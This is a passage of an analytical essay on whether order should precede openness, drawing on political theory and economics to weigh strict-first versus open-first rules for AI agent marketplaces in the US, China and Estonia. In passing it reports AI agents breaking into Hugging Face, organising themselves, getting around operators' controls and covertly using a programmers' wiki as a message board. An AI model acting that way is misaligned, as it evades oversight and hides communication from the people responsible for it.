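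Civic capital has a similar problem. Dallago argues that Djankov and colleagues bring it in from outside their theory, and that selfish people would have little reason to invest in something everyone can use for free. He also points out that mafias need a lot of it, so cooperation alone doesn't keep losses low, as was also the case with the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

He also objects that "society" can't choose an institution, because only people and organisations can act. But he goes too far in claiming that Djankov and colleagues consider no internal cause of bad institutions. In their section on politics, they explain that rulers often choose institutions that keep them in power, though voting, bargaining and pressure from merchants can lead to better ones. Their explanation doesn't cover the open internet, where no legislature or owner has authority over all the agents.

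Dallago's most useful criticism for anyone writing rules for agents is that the frontier ignores the cost of changing institutions. In the tracing example, moving from regulation to courts reduces the total loss from 7 to 5 a year. If the move costs 10, it takes five years to pay for itself. An agency that would lose its staff and budget has a strong reason to make the move cost more, and a government that expects to lose office in two years has little reason to start it.

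## Must order come before freedom? Political theories of sequence

The right ranking of values could depend on a society's stage of development, since a reform that would do too much harm today may be workable in ten years. Several political theorists think it does, and that a poor or newly founded society may need to give order a higher priority than a rich and settled one does.

"Order comes first" can mean that openness needs order, since people can't campaign or trade safely during a civil war. It can mean that order tends to lead to openness, because people who are safe and fed begin to demand a say. Or it can mean that openness should wait until order is secure. These claims need different evidence, and only the third is about what a government should do. Most of the writers in this section focus on democratic participation, though some also discuss freedom of entry.

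### Huntington's gap

In *Political Order in Changing Societies*, Huntington (1968) tried to explain why so many developing countries had become violent. He counted 34 rebellions, coups and wars under way in 1958 and 57 in 1965. In the two decades after the Second World War, 17 of the 20 Latin American countries had successful coups. American officials had assumed that aid would bring growth and growth would bring stability.

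Huntington thought growth could do the opposite. It moves people to cities, teaches them to read and leads them to expect a voice in politics. If parties, courts and civil services don't develop as quickly, the new groups have no accepted way to press their demands, and they turn to riots or support a coup. He expressed this as a ratio:

political instability = political participation / political institutionalisation.

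Instability here is the ratio of participation to the strength of institutions. In an invented example, participation doubles from 2 to 4 while institutional strength grows from 2 to 2.5, so instability rises from 1 to 1.6. Institutions count as stronger when people value them and they can outlast their founders.

Huntington concluded that people can have order without liberty but "cannot have liberty without order", because authority has to exist before anyone can limit it. Hobbes would have agreed, but Huntington wants institutions strong enough to absorb large numbers of new participants, not just an end to fighting.

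A government can lower Huntington's ratio of participation to institutions by keeping people out of politics or by building institutions, and the formula gives no reason to prefer keeping them out. Huntington cites India in the 1950s, which was one of the world's poorest countries but was stable because of the Congress Party. India gave every adult a vote at its first general election, in 1951–52. Huntington's defenders can argue that the institution came first, since Congress was already more than sixty years old. But Congress had become strong by drawing millions of people into politics against a colonial government that wanted them kept out. Participation can therefore build institutions as well as strain them, so the two parts of the ratio aren't independent.

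Huntington also treated the Soviet Union as a well-governed country, alongside the United States and Britain. In a foreword to the 2006 edition, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama points out that the Soviet system looked powerful almost until it collapsed, when it turned out that many people, including senior communists, didn't believe in it. The Soviet case shows that a closed government can be fragile even after decades without a coup.

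### Rulers who promise to open up later

According to Fukuyama's foreword, Huntington laid the groundwork for a strategy called the "authoritarian transition". A modernising dictator first establishes order, law and a growing economy, and the country adds democracy later. Fukuyama's examples are Park Chung-hee in South Korea, Chiang Ching-kuo in Taiwan, Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Suharto in Indonesia.

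All four presided over fast growth, but their record on democracy is much weaker. Chiang ended martial law in 1987 and tolerated an opposition party. South Korea democratised the same year after mass protests, eight years after Park's assassination. Suharto held on until an economic crisis helped force him out in 1998, and one party has governed Singapore since 1959. Even among the strategy's listed successes, only Chiang came close to opening the political system himself.

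Carothers (2007), in *How Democracies Emerge*, calls the belief behind this strategy the "sequencing fallacy". Supporters of the strategy assume that autocrats are better than new democracies at building the rule of law and an effective state. But an impartial court might rule against the autocrat's allies, and a civil service with its own authority might refuse his orders. An autocrat who wants growth may still not build these institutions, since an economy can grow without much progress towards the rule of law. Olson's secure ruler would protect his subjects' property to tax it, but he would still have little reason to create a court that could remove him.

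In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), Daniel Treisman examined democratisations since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choice could explain at most about a third. In the rest, rulers were trying to hold on to power and made a mistake, such as calling an election they then lost. Historians may disagree about what particular rulers intended, but the pattern is a reason to doubt a ruler's promise to open up later. It also weakens the claim that order leads to openness, because many of these openings came when a ruler's control failed.

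Removing a ruler doesn't guarantee democracy either. *Democratization During the Third Wave* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2016) discusses the transitions that began in 1974. Many of the later ones, perhaps most, produced "competitive authoritarian" regimes, which hold real elections but tilt them heavily towards the people in power. Supporters of sequencing can say that these countries held elections too soon. Carothers's side can answer that these are further examples of rulers refusing to give up control, even while holding elections.

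Carothers accepts that democracy needs a state with a monopoly of force and some minimal ability to function, but denies that it must wait for a capable, efficient and impartial one. He accepts that poverty, ethnic divisions and concentrated wealth make democracy harder. Where these obstacles are large, he recommends starting with small but real steps, such as local elections and room for independent associations and media. This is a much better answer to Huntington than demanding national elections everywhere at once, though Carothers admits that some countries show no sign of even small steps.

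### When liberty takes priority

The American philosopher John Rawls gave liberty absolute priority, but only in societies that have reached a certain point. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that a just society may not trade basic liberties for economic gains, however large. The basic liberties include voting, free speech, freedom of conscience and protection from arbitrary arrest. They don't include a general right to start any business, so this priority covers much of democratic participation but hardly any of freedom of entry.

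Rawls applied this rule only under "reasonably favourable conditions". Without them, a society may restrict equal liberties, but only if it must do so to reach conditions in which everyone can enjoy those liberties. He originally argued that very poor people have urgent material needs, and that further gains in wealth matter less as those needs are met. Beyond some level, it would no longer make sense to give up liberty for more wealth.

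H. L. A. Hart objected that even in a rich society, some people might sensibly trade a little political liberty for a higher income. Rawls accepted that his account of liberty had serious gaps. He later based liberty's priority on people's need for it to develop a sense of justice and to form and revise a view of what makes life worthwhile. That argument doesn't depend on extra money mattering less to people as they get richer.

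A dictator would find it difficult to use Rawls's condition as an excuse. Rawls later explained that favourable conditions depend on a society's culture, its experience of running institutions and its wealth, which "need not be especially high". They don't depend on whether anyone in power wants to grant the liberties. If free elections would work in a country but its president won't hold them, the country already meets the condition. The president also has to show that restricting the liberties is necessary and will lead to liberty, which is what Carothers doubts.

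The economist Amartya Sen challenges the idea that a society develops first and becomes free afterwards. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he defines development as the growth of people's real freedoms, including the ability to avoid hunger, go to school and take part in politics. By this definition, a government that bans opposition parties makes its country less developed in one respect, even if incomes rise.

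Sen adds evidence about famine because a definition can't show that political freedom helps with food or schools. He claims that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Rulers don't starve in a famine, but elected rulers can lose office over one, and a free press tells them early that food is running out. In China's famine of 1958–61, close to 30 million people died, by the estimate Sen uses. Officials had exaggerated harvests so much that the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

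Critics point to deaths from hunger in Malawi in 2002, under an elected government, though people disagree about whether that was a substantial famine. Sen also acknowledges that democratic India failed to end everyday malnutrition, which rarely makes news. His argument is therefore strongest for sudden disasters. In those cases, a poor country needs political freedom more than a rich one does, which counts against treating freedom as a benefit to be added later.

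### From limited to open access

While Sen and Carothers say less about why powerful people would fight to prevent openness, North, Wallis and Weingast (2006) centre *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History* on this question. They argue that in most societies of the past 10,000 years, several groups could use violence and no state had a monopoly on it. These groups kept the peace by sharing out privileges, such as exclusive rights to trade or to hold land. The privileges brought them "rents", meaning profits above what competition would allow, and fighting would have put those rents at risk. North, Wallis and Weingast call this arrangement a limited access order.

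Suppose, with invented numbers, that two lords each earn 10 a year from their monopolies. A war would destroy part of this income, leaving the winner with 12 and the loser with nothing. At even odds, each lord can expect 6 from fighting, so they stay at peace. A reformer then opens their markets to newcomers, and each lord's income falls to 5. If the winner of a war could close the markets again and earn 12, each lord can still expect 6 from fighting. Both now prefer war, because free entry has taken away the monopoly income that kept them at peace.

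This is why North, Wallis and colleagues (2007), in *Limited Access Orders in the Developing World*, expect institutions copied from rich countries to disappoint. Elections, for example, give voters little choice if a district that supports the opposition may lose its water supply. Laws that make central banks independent are associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where powerful people can ignore the law.

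In an open access order, any citizen can form a company, party or association, and the law treats them all alike. Competition protects this arrangement. If the government gives one firm a monopoly, its rivals can organise against the decision and support another party. Citizens may be only part of the population. North and colleagues suggest that an open order can probably sustain itself if a third of people have full rights, but not if only 5% do.

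They name three "doorstep conditions" that make it possible to move from limited to open access:

| Condition | What it requires | What it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of law for elites | Courts treat powerful people of the same standing alike | A lord can enforce a contract against another lord |
| Organisations that outlive their members, including the state | Obligations continue when the people in charge change | A new king has to repay the last king's loans |
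| Political control of the military | One political authority commands the armed forces, and other groups can resist misuse | A merchant no longer needs an armed protector |

In the example, the lords can't fight over their lost income if neither has an army. More generally, the three conditions let powerful people deal safely with others they don't know personally. They may then find it profitable to let more people in. A shareholder, for instance, can get a better price if outsiders can buy her shares, and outsiders will pay more if courts protect them too.

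Openness sometimes comes by accident. In the 1810s, Massachusetts began taxing banks' capital to limit the number of banks. As North and colleagues describe, the state soon found that the tax earned it more than its own bank shares did, so it sold the shares and let new banks open. By the early 1830s, the tax supplied more than half the state's revenue, and Massachusetts had more banks than any other state.

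Meeting the three doorstep conditions doesn't force a society to become open. North and his co-authors think that Athens, the Roman Republic and the city-states of Renaissance Italy may all have reached the doorstep without going further. They place Germany there in 1913, but it moved a long way back under the Nazis. Their account therefore supports the claim that openness needs a certain kind of order, but it doesn't show that order will lead to openness. It does give a reason for caution about sudden reform. However, the three conditions concern particular institutions, and a dictator who keeps the peace by putting himself above the courts isn't creating those institutions.

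The evidence for the three conditions is fairly thin. North and colleagues drew them from the history of Europe and North America and say that transitions since 1950 need more research. North, Wallis and Weingast write in *Violence and Social Orders* (2009) that only some 25 countries have made the transition. With so few cases, it's hard to distinguish conditions a country must meet from features the early successes happened to share.

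Other critics question the timing and the mechanism. Van Bavel, Ansink and van Besouw (2017), in *Understanding the economics of limited access orders*, combine a formal model with historical research and date the start of the relevant developments earlier. If they're right, order and openness may have grown together for longer than the doorstep account suggests. Aligica and Sterpan (2015), in *Transitions to Open Access Orders and Polycentricity*, argue that a pact among elites doesn't fully explain why impersonal rules are efficient. If ordinary traders also learn the value of such rules, some of the pressure to adopt them could come from outside the elite.

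### Fukuyama's state, law and accountability

In *The Origins of Political Order* (2011) and *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), Fukuyama argues that a successful modern democracy needs a capable state, the rule of law and a government accountable to its people. The state concentrates power, while law and accountability restrain it. Countries may acquire these institutions in different sequences, and the sequence can affect for generations how well they work.

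His comparison of Prussia and the United States explains why. Prussia built a professional civil service before it had mass elections, so later politicians couldn't easily hand out its jobs to their supporters. The United States gave the vote to most white men by the 1830s, when its federal administration was still small and weak. Parties won elections by promising supporters government jobs, so they had good reason to resist a civil service based on merit. Congress didn't pass the first major reform until 1883.

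The American case also counts against delaying democracy, because a democracy did eventually repair its state. Farmers, businesses and professionals who were tired of bad administration could campaign for reform. On Prussia's route, keeping people out of government damaged order. *How Democracy Was Born* (Berman, 2007) describes the German Empire of 1871, which had an efficient civil service and the rule of law. Its parliament could block important laws but couldn't dismiss the chancellor, and the kaiser alone controlled foreign policy. As more Germans found that they couldn't influence the government, many turned to extreme groups. By 1914, some conservatives were willing to risk military adventures to prevent democracy.

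Berman also argues that very few mature democracies followed the path often attributed to England, where law and a working state came well before mass voting. Even a terrible failed attempt at democracy can limit what later rulers can do. France proclaimed a republic with universal suffrage in 1793, and by 1799 it had gone through the Terror, with an estimated 20,000 to 40,000 executions, and a military coup. But it never fully returned to the old system, and even the king restored in 1814 ruled under a constitution, with a parliament and equality before the law.

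"Build the state first" may also be advice that few countries could follow today. In his 2006 foreword to Huntington, Fukuyama notes that violence was a key ingredient in making the strong states of Europe and East Asia, and that the present international system discourages wars of conquest. *The Debate on “Sequencing”* (Carothers 2007) summarises a debate in which Fukuyama pointed to the tension between building a state by force and creating liberal institutions. His history explains well why some democracies have weak states, but it offers little guidance on how a country without a strong state should build one.

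### What followed democratisation

If openness had to wait for development, countries that democratised early should have grown more slowly as a result. Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson tested this in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, including 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves back.

Countries often democratise during a recession, and some recovery would follow anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. The team therefore controlled for each country's income in the previous four years, its lasting characteristics and worldwide changes. They also studied democratisation that followed waves in neighbouring countries, because it was less likely to reflect a country's own economic prospects.

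They estimated that democracy raises income per person by about 20% in the long run. In a simplified version of the calculation, income rises by 0.8% in the first year, and 96% of any increase carries over to the next. The total effect is

0.8 × (1 + 0.96 + 0.96² + …) = 0.8/0.04 = 20%.

The result is sensitive to how much carries over. At 95% the total would be 16%, and at 97% it would be about 27%.

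The effect was similar in richer and poorer countries. This is the finding most relevant to sequence, because it is hard to reconcile with the view that poor countries have to choose between democracy and growth. It doesn't show that democracy works without any order, since the sample contains few countries where the state had completely collapsed.

Later researchers reached different estimates from the same data. Chen, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2019) corrected a statistical bias and found a substantially larger effect. Eberhardt (2022) allowed the effect to vary between countries and found a smaller but still positive average. Imai, Kim and Wang (2023) matched countries that changed regime with similar ones that didn't. They found that, over the first few years, becoming a democracy had little effect but returning to autocracy caused a clear loss. The 20% figure is therefore uncertain,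 but none of these studies found that democratising made countries poorer on average.

Evidence that wealth leads to democracy is weaker than it looks. Rich countries are more often democracies, but in 2008 Acemoglu, Robinson and two colleagues found that this relationship disappears when they compared each country with its own past. Przeworski and colleagues, whose work North and colleagues discuss, argue that democracy is no more likely to begin in a rich country but is far more likely to survive there. If so, waiting for growth won't bring democracy, though growth may help a democracy last if it begins for other reasons.

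The danger of war is a better argument for delay. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder (1995) compared changes of government with wars between 1811 and 1980. States that went straight from full autocracy to mass democracy were about twice as likely to fight a war in the next decade as states that stayed autocratic. They argue that where parties and courts are weak, politicians who suddenly need votes can win support by stirring up nationalism. In *Electing to Fight* (2005), they narrowed the claim to incomplete transitions in countries with weak institutions.

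Vipin Narang and Rebecca Nelson (2009) found that this narrower result depended heavily on a few wars around the break-up of the Ottoman Empire, and that no country of the dangerous type had fought a war with another state since the First World War. Mansfield and Snyder defended their result, but a claim about today's democracies shouldn't rest on so few old cases. Civil war is a more serious worry. Cederman, Hug and Krebs (2010) linked its outbreak both to democratisation and to moves towards autocracy, so a government can't avoid the danger just by closing its political system.

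### Needing order and waiting for it

Even if Huntington is right that liberty needs order, it doesn't follow that a government should delay liberty. Two things that depend on each other can develop together. Elections, for example, work better with organised parties, but parties usually organise to win elections. A country may also already have enough order for openness, even if more would be welcome.

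The case for waiting depends on three further premises: order is still below the necessary level, opening up now would put it at risk, and whoever rules in the meantime will improve conditions and then give up power. Carothers objects to the last of these, and a rough calculation shows how much the case depends on it.

Suppose that lasting openness has a value of 1, staying closed has a value of 0, and a failed attempt at openness has a value of −0.3 because of the violence that follows. An attempt today succeeds 40% of the time, so its expected value is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.22. After ten years of firm rule, an attempt would succeed 70% of the time and have an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.61. Waiting is therefore far better if the ruler is certain to allow the later attempt. If the chance of that is only one in three, the expected value of waiting falls to about 0.20, slightly less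 than that of acting now. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the ten years without liberty and assumes that life under the ruler is no worse than neutral.

If the loss from a failed attempt rises to 0.6, the same calculation favours waiting. Acting today is then worth only 0.04, while waiting is worth about 0.17 even with the unreliable ruler. So the evidence on civil war matters a good deal, and a country close to civil war may have reason to delay a national election. But this argument applies to particular risks and would rarely justify banning newspapers or local councils as well. I think the evidence supports establishing a minimum of order first and then opening up in steps, with dates or conditions that the ruler can't change alone.

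### Which premises concern people

Some of these premises may not apply to societies of AI agents. Huntington attributes instability to people whose expectations rise faster than their influence. An agent shut out of a market needn't resent it, though its principal might. Rawls's and Sen's arguments concern people's needs and liberties, so they apply to principals and to other people the agents affect. North and colleagues' lords keep the peace only because they gain more from their privileges than they would from war. A company that loses its monopoly over a marketplace usually has no army, so protecting its profits is less likely to be necessary for peace. Fukuyama's civil services took generations to form their habits, whereas an operator might change an agent's habits overnight. The estimates of growth and war come from countries and can't be applied to a marketplace. Carothers's premise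 needs the least adjustment, because it requires only a controller who benefits from staying in control, such as a company that promises to share power over its platform next year.

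## Early and later rules for the agent economy

A company that promises to share power over its platform once the market matures ought to say what counts as mature. People call agent markets "early" because there are few agents, nobody knows how they will fail, victims have no practical way to hold anyone liable, or technical standards are still changing, and these conditions can end years apart.

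### Early in what sense?

Millions of people have set up Muse, so shopping agents may already be past the early stage in number of users. But firms still rarely connect their agents to other firms' agents, so trade between agents is less advanced.

A strict rule can become useless as agents do more. If an agent buys one laptop a year, its owner can sensibly approve the purchase by hand. But @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, warned in August that people who face constant approval requests may start accepting them by reflex.

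It's harder to say when the period of unknown failures ends. Few people expected OpenAI's agents to organise themselves as they did in July 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that three American agencies have since published ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that get around their operators' controls during training and testing. These should help, but each new model can fail in a way the last one didn't, so even a market with hundreds of millions of agents might still be in this early period.

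Liability works when a person harmed by an agent can find a person or firm to pay. Estonia plans an official code for AI agents, but in ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*, the head of an industry association says it isn't clear enough who is responsible for what when an agent sends a firm's data to the national statistics office. Estonia is also late in setting up supervision under the EU's AI Act, and ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that the decisions may have to wait for the next parliament.

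Standards for agents are also unsettled. In July, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) said that China had decided to write its own standard partly because there was no consensus on MCP and A2A, two existing agent protocols.

Suppose that a market has a million agents by 2027 and an agreed protocol by 2028, but courts don't settle the main liability questions until 2030. A promise to stay strict "until the early stage ends" could refer to any of these years, and a company that wants to keep its strict rules will choose the last. It would be better for each rule to last only as long as the problem it addresses. If the laptop site asks for a $320 deposit because buyers can't sue dishonest sellers, it should drop the deposit once they can, even if the protocol is still changing.

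### The case for starting strict

Agents can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. In another invented example, a flaw costs buyers $2 per purchase and takes two days to find. Buyers lose $4,000 if agents make 1,000 purchases a day, and $4 million if they make a million. A temporary cap on purchases limits the loss even if nobody can predict the flaw.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading seems to have triggered a sudden collapse in American share prices. It warns that a similar crash among AI agents could spread to the rest of the economy if agents and people trade freely with one another.

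Waiting also gives people time to learn. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that people have an extra reason to delay a decision, such as building on wild land, if they can't undo it and expect to know more later. For agents, this favours strict rules where mistakes are permanent, such as leaking medical records. It matters less for overcharging, because a shop can refund the money. But the argument counts against strict rules that would themselves be hard to undo.

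### How an early choice becomes permanent

In 1985, the economic historian Paul David used the QWERTY keyboard to explain how an early choice can last. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Manufacturers could switch layouts more cheaply than typists could retrain, so makers of other keyboards adopted QWERTY.

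The economist W. Brian Arthur published a model of this process in 1989. In one of his examples, people choose in turn between two technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology B is worth 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. The first user picks A, which makes A slightly better for the next, and so everyone picks A. After 50 adoptions, A is worth 15, while B would have been worth 19 if the same 50 people had chosen it. But anyone who switches alone gets only 4, because nobody else has adopted B.

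Arthur also showed that chance can decide the winner when people's tastes differ. In a made-up example, half of all developers prefer one agent protocol by 3 points, the other half prefer its rival by 3, and each existing user makes a protocol worth 1 point more. Developers arrive in random order. Once either protocol is four users ahead, even developers who prefer its rival will choose it. On average, one protocol reaches that lead after only 16 developers have chosen.

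Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1990 that QWERTY may not have been a mistake. They found weak evidence that a rival layout was faster, and pointed to a 1956 government test in which the rival showed no advantage. A standard can also last because it's good enough. So if everybody still uses today's agent protocols in 2036, that alone won't prove that anyone is stuck with them.

Lock-in is still a good argument for starting open. If strict early rules admit only a few large developers, shops will write their software for those developers' agents, and regulators will write later rules with them in mind. A start-up that arrives in year three with a better agent is then like Arthur's unused technology. But an open start can also end in lock-in, as it did with the two protocols, where nobody restricted entry. Open entry lets challengers in, but they may still be unable to displace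 the leader.

### What the internet gained and lost by starting open

The early internet is a common example of a successful open start. David Clark, one of its chief architects, ranked its main design goals in a 1988 paper. The first was to keep communication going when parts of the network failed. Making it easy to attach a new computer came sixth out of seven, and keeping account of who used the network's resources came last. Clark explained that the designers had a military network in mind, and that the ranking for a commercial one would have swapped the first and last goals.

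The network carried data without checking what the data was for, so people could invent new uses without asking its operators for permission. Tim Berners-Lee did this when he built the web, and in 1993 his employer, the physics laboratory CERN, let anyone use the software for free.

The low priority given to accountability caused problems. The email standard of 1982 let senders put almost any return address on a message, and engineers have spent decades adding checks against forgery and spam. In 1988, a self-copying program disabled an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then connected to the internet. Changing the basic design has also been slow. In the 1990s, engineers foresaw that the internet would run out of addresses and published a new system with vastly more, but roughly half of Google's users still connect through the old one.

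The internet wasn't open to everyone when its designers made these choices. Most early users worked at universities, research firms or military bodies, and the main American academic network restricted commercial traffic until the 1990s. These users mostly trusted one another, so the lack of identity checks did little harm. By the time the public arrived, too many machines relied on the old protocols for anyone to replace them. Restricting access at first can therefore hide problems that will appear once a system opens. Similarly, the operators of a marketplace that admits only approved agents will learn little about how strangers' agents behave.

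### Strict first or open first?

An illustration with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. In the early stage, strict rules yield 6 and open rules yield 4. In the later stage, open rules yield 10 and strict rules yield 5. Starting strict and then opening up would be best, with a total of 16. But suppose that whoever controls the strict rules opens up only with probability p. The strict start is then worth

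6 + 10p + 5(1 − p) = 11 + 5p.

The open start is worth 4 + 10 = 14, so the strict start is better only if p is greater than 0.6.

If an open start carries a 30% risk of a disaster that destroys all the later value, it is worth only 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 11. The two starts then tie when p is zero, and the strict start is better for any higher p. For a disaster risk of r, the open start is worth 14 − 10r, and the strict start is better if p is greater than 0.6 − 2r. At a 10% risk, for example, the strict start is better if the chance of opening later is above 40%.

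The length of the later stage also matters. If it lasts four times as long, so that open rules yield 40 and strict rules 20, a strict start needs a p above 0.9 when there is no risk of disaster, and above 0.3 with the 30% risk. The longer the later stage, the more is lost if strict rules become permanent, so a few good early years are not enough to justify a strict start.

These calculations assume that strict rules prevent the disaster altogether. If the controller learns nothing during the strict stage, opening later could carry the same 30% risk. The later open stage would then be worth 7 on average, and the strict start 11 + 2p. The strict start still isn't worse than the open one, but opening later now adds only 2 to its value instead of 5. The calculations also assume that the rules of an open market can't be tightened in time to prevent the disaster. If they can, the risk is lower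 and the case for starting open is stronger.

People who disagree about early rules may therefore share values but estimate p or r differently. Carothers's "sequencing fallacy" is in effect the mistake of assuming that p is high.

### Designed or spontaneous, walled off or permeable

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify agent markets by whether they are designed deliberately or emerge as people adopt agents. They also classify them by whether their boundary with the human economy is permeable or impermeable, which depends on how easily events on one side affect the other.

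| | Walled off | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | Agents trade test money in a closed trial | Agents trade real goods under rules that somebody planned |
| Spontaneous | Practical barriers happen to keep agents' trade separate | Agents join the ordinary economy under whatever rules exist |

A strict-first plan begins with a designed, walled-off market and makes it more permeable as people learn. Tomašev and colleagues suggest something like this for high-risk sectors, where agents may first have to pass tests in a sealed environment. Low-risk sectors may not need that stage. They expect the default to be a spontaneous and highly permeable market, which amounts to agents taking part in the existing economy.

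Opening the boundary is easier than closing it. Suppose twenty marketplaces agree that agents may spend only a special agent currency, which they accept from one another's agents. If one marketplace starts exchanging the currency for dollars, agents from all the others can cash out there, so the boundary holds only if all twenty maintain it. Tomašev and colleagues similarly regard permeability as a collective property that no single actor controls. This favours starting with a closed boundary, because people who start with an open one may never manage to close it.

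A closed agent economy may also become connected to the outside economy before anybody decides to open it. *Open at the Top; Open at the Bottom* describes how players of online games began selling virtual possessions for real money on sites such as eBay. According to the paper, some game companies discouraged the trade, while others tolerated it because they thought it was practically impossible to close off their worlds.

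Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless for everyday trade. Researchers could still learn from one, and *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes simulated economies in which policymakers could test regulations and market designs before using them. But opening a market to the outside economy doesn't relax the rules inside it, so it doesn't ensure a high p. The laptop site, for example, could let agents spend dollars and still demand a $320 deposit from every seller.

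### What three governments put first in 2026

The United States started with voluntary standards. In February, NIST launched a programme to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on identity for agents. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists wide adoption and American dominance among its aims. Security is partly a means to adoption, since NIST worries that without reliable and compatible agents, developers may face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" (quoted in Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*). The programme doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing an agent, so in practice it puts freedom of entry first and relies on shared standards for order. Although the guidance is voluntary, Mondaq expects it to become a de facto standard.

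NIST became more specific on 27 October, when it published ten principles for agent identity, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Each agent would have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and only minimal, temporary access. It would leave a record of its actions that it couldn't alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles.

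More than 600 responses to an earlier paper helped to shape the principles, though the people who responded had no vote. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, one question in the earlier paper was whether an agent should keep one identity or have identities tied to particular tasks. A lasting identity helps buyers recognise a cheat.

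China started with registration. Its standard for connecting agents, announced in June, has a registration provider verify each agent and give it a unique code and credentials, which the provider can suspend or revoke. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact. The standard puts order first, along with predictability about which agent is acting, though keeping a code unique is harder than issuing it because operators can copy agents.

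The Chinese standard is less strict than it may sound. It consists of seven guidance documents whose aims include connecting isolated systems and making innovation cheaper as well as improving traceability, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had more than 70 "key enterprises" help write it, which gave established firms an early say. Separate guidelines from May support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public safety, according to a translation on Coinlive. China therefore seems to be planning stricter rules for some sectors than for others, much as Tomašev and colleagues suggest.

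Estonia started with a legal link between an agent and a person. In June 2026, the Government of Estonia announced "AI ID codes" that would let agents act for people, companies and organisations within set limits (*Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, 2026). An owner could, for example, let an agent prepare a payment only up to a certain amount.

The plan has since become much smaller. By September, the government had dropped the idea of giving agents personal identification codes, and ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes* reports that people would remain responsible for what their agents do. By late October, the plan was to let only private individuals register agents at first, with one agent each. Registration would be voluntary, and no service would have to accept the code.

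Estonian critics mostly object to the order of the government's steps. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, complained that the law was ready before the technology and warned that registration achieves little unless agents can prove their identity securely. The lawyer Peeter P. Mõtsküla, in *Tehisaruagendid vajavad kaelarihmu, mitte passe*, argues that the state should first settle what an agent may do and who is liable for it. Sten Tikerpe, also a lawyer, found in *TI-agentidele "isikukoodide" andmise eelnõu on täiesti toores* that the draft gave service providers no access to the register, so a bank couldn't have used it to check whom an agent represented.

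The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, replied that legal and technical work were happening in parallel, and that changing the law first would prevent delays later. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 12 November the cabinet approved a bill to amend the Public Information Act. Parliament must still approve the bill, so elected representatives have more say over it than over the American or Chinese standards.

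### Keeping a strict start from becoming permanent

Anyone who proposes starting with strict rules should also explain how to raise p, the chance that the rules will open up. Expiry dates can raise p because they change what happens when people can't agree. Suppose the laptop site can change its rules only if its owner and a sellers' council both agree, and each is equally likely to favour opening up or staying strict. Without an expiry date, the rules open up only if both favour it, so p is 0.25. If the strict rules expire unless both vote to renew them, then with the same preferences p is 0.75, which exceeds the 0.6 threshold in the earlier example.

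Anyone who can renew a rule can keep it in force past its expiry date. The US Congress set sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. A platform owner with sole control of the rules could do the same without a vote. Expiry works better when renewal takes some effort and letting the rule lapse hurts nobody powerful. Internet engineers, for example, set draft protocols to expire after about six months. *Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), a draft that proposes a way to connect agents, came out in February with an expiry date of 9 August.

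A trigger ends a rule when some measure of safety reaches a set level, such as less than 3% dishonest sales in each of six consecutive months. Established sellers could keep the rule in place by cheating. If the laptop site has about 83 sales a month, three dishonest ones push the rate above 3% and restart the six months. The owner could do the same by counting borderline descriptions as lies, so an outside auditor should do the measuring.

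Strict rules can also make it slower to collect the evidence needed to end them. If a serious failure occurs once in 10,000 purchases, it takes about 30,000 purchases to have a 95% chance of seeing one. An open market with 30,000 purchases a month would reach that number in a month, but a strict one with 1,000 a month would need two and a half years. Some failures are also discovered late. ERR News reports that, according to a research group, OpenAI's agents began using a German programmers' wiki as a message board in May, but the group published its findings only in September. A safety check in July could have missed this activity.

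It may be best to combine the two devices, so that a rule expires on a fixed date unless evidence shows it's still necessary. People who want to keep the rule then have to produce that evidence. I wouldn't use this default where a failure could kill people, because the danger might be real even if the data to show it is missing.

Limited trials keep possible losses small. If 1,000 agents can each spend at most $200, they can't lose more than $200,000 even if they all fail. But small trials miss problems that arise only when many agents act at once. In the earlier restaurant example, a trial with 1,000 agents would have taken at most 5,000 of the million tables, and nobody would have noticed. Services can block a trial by refusing to take part, as banks and shops could do in Estonia. A company that runs its own trial can also keep it going indefinitely by asking for more data.

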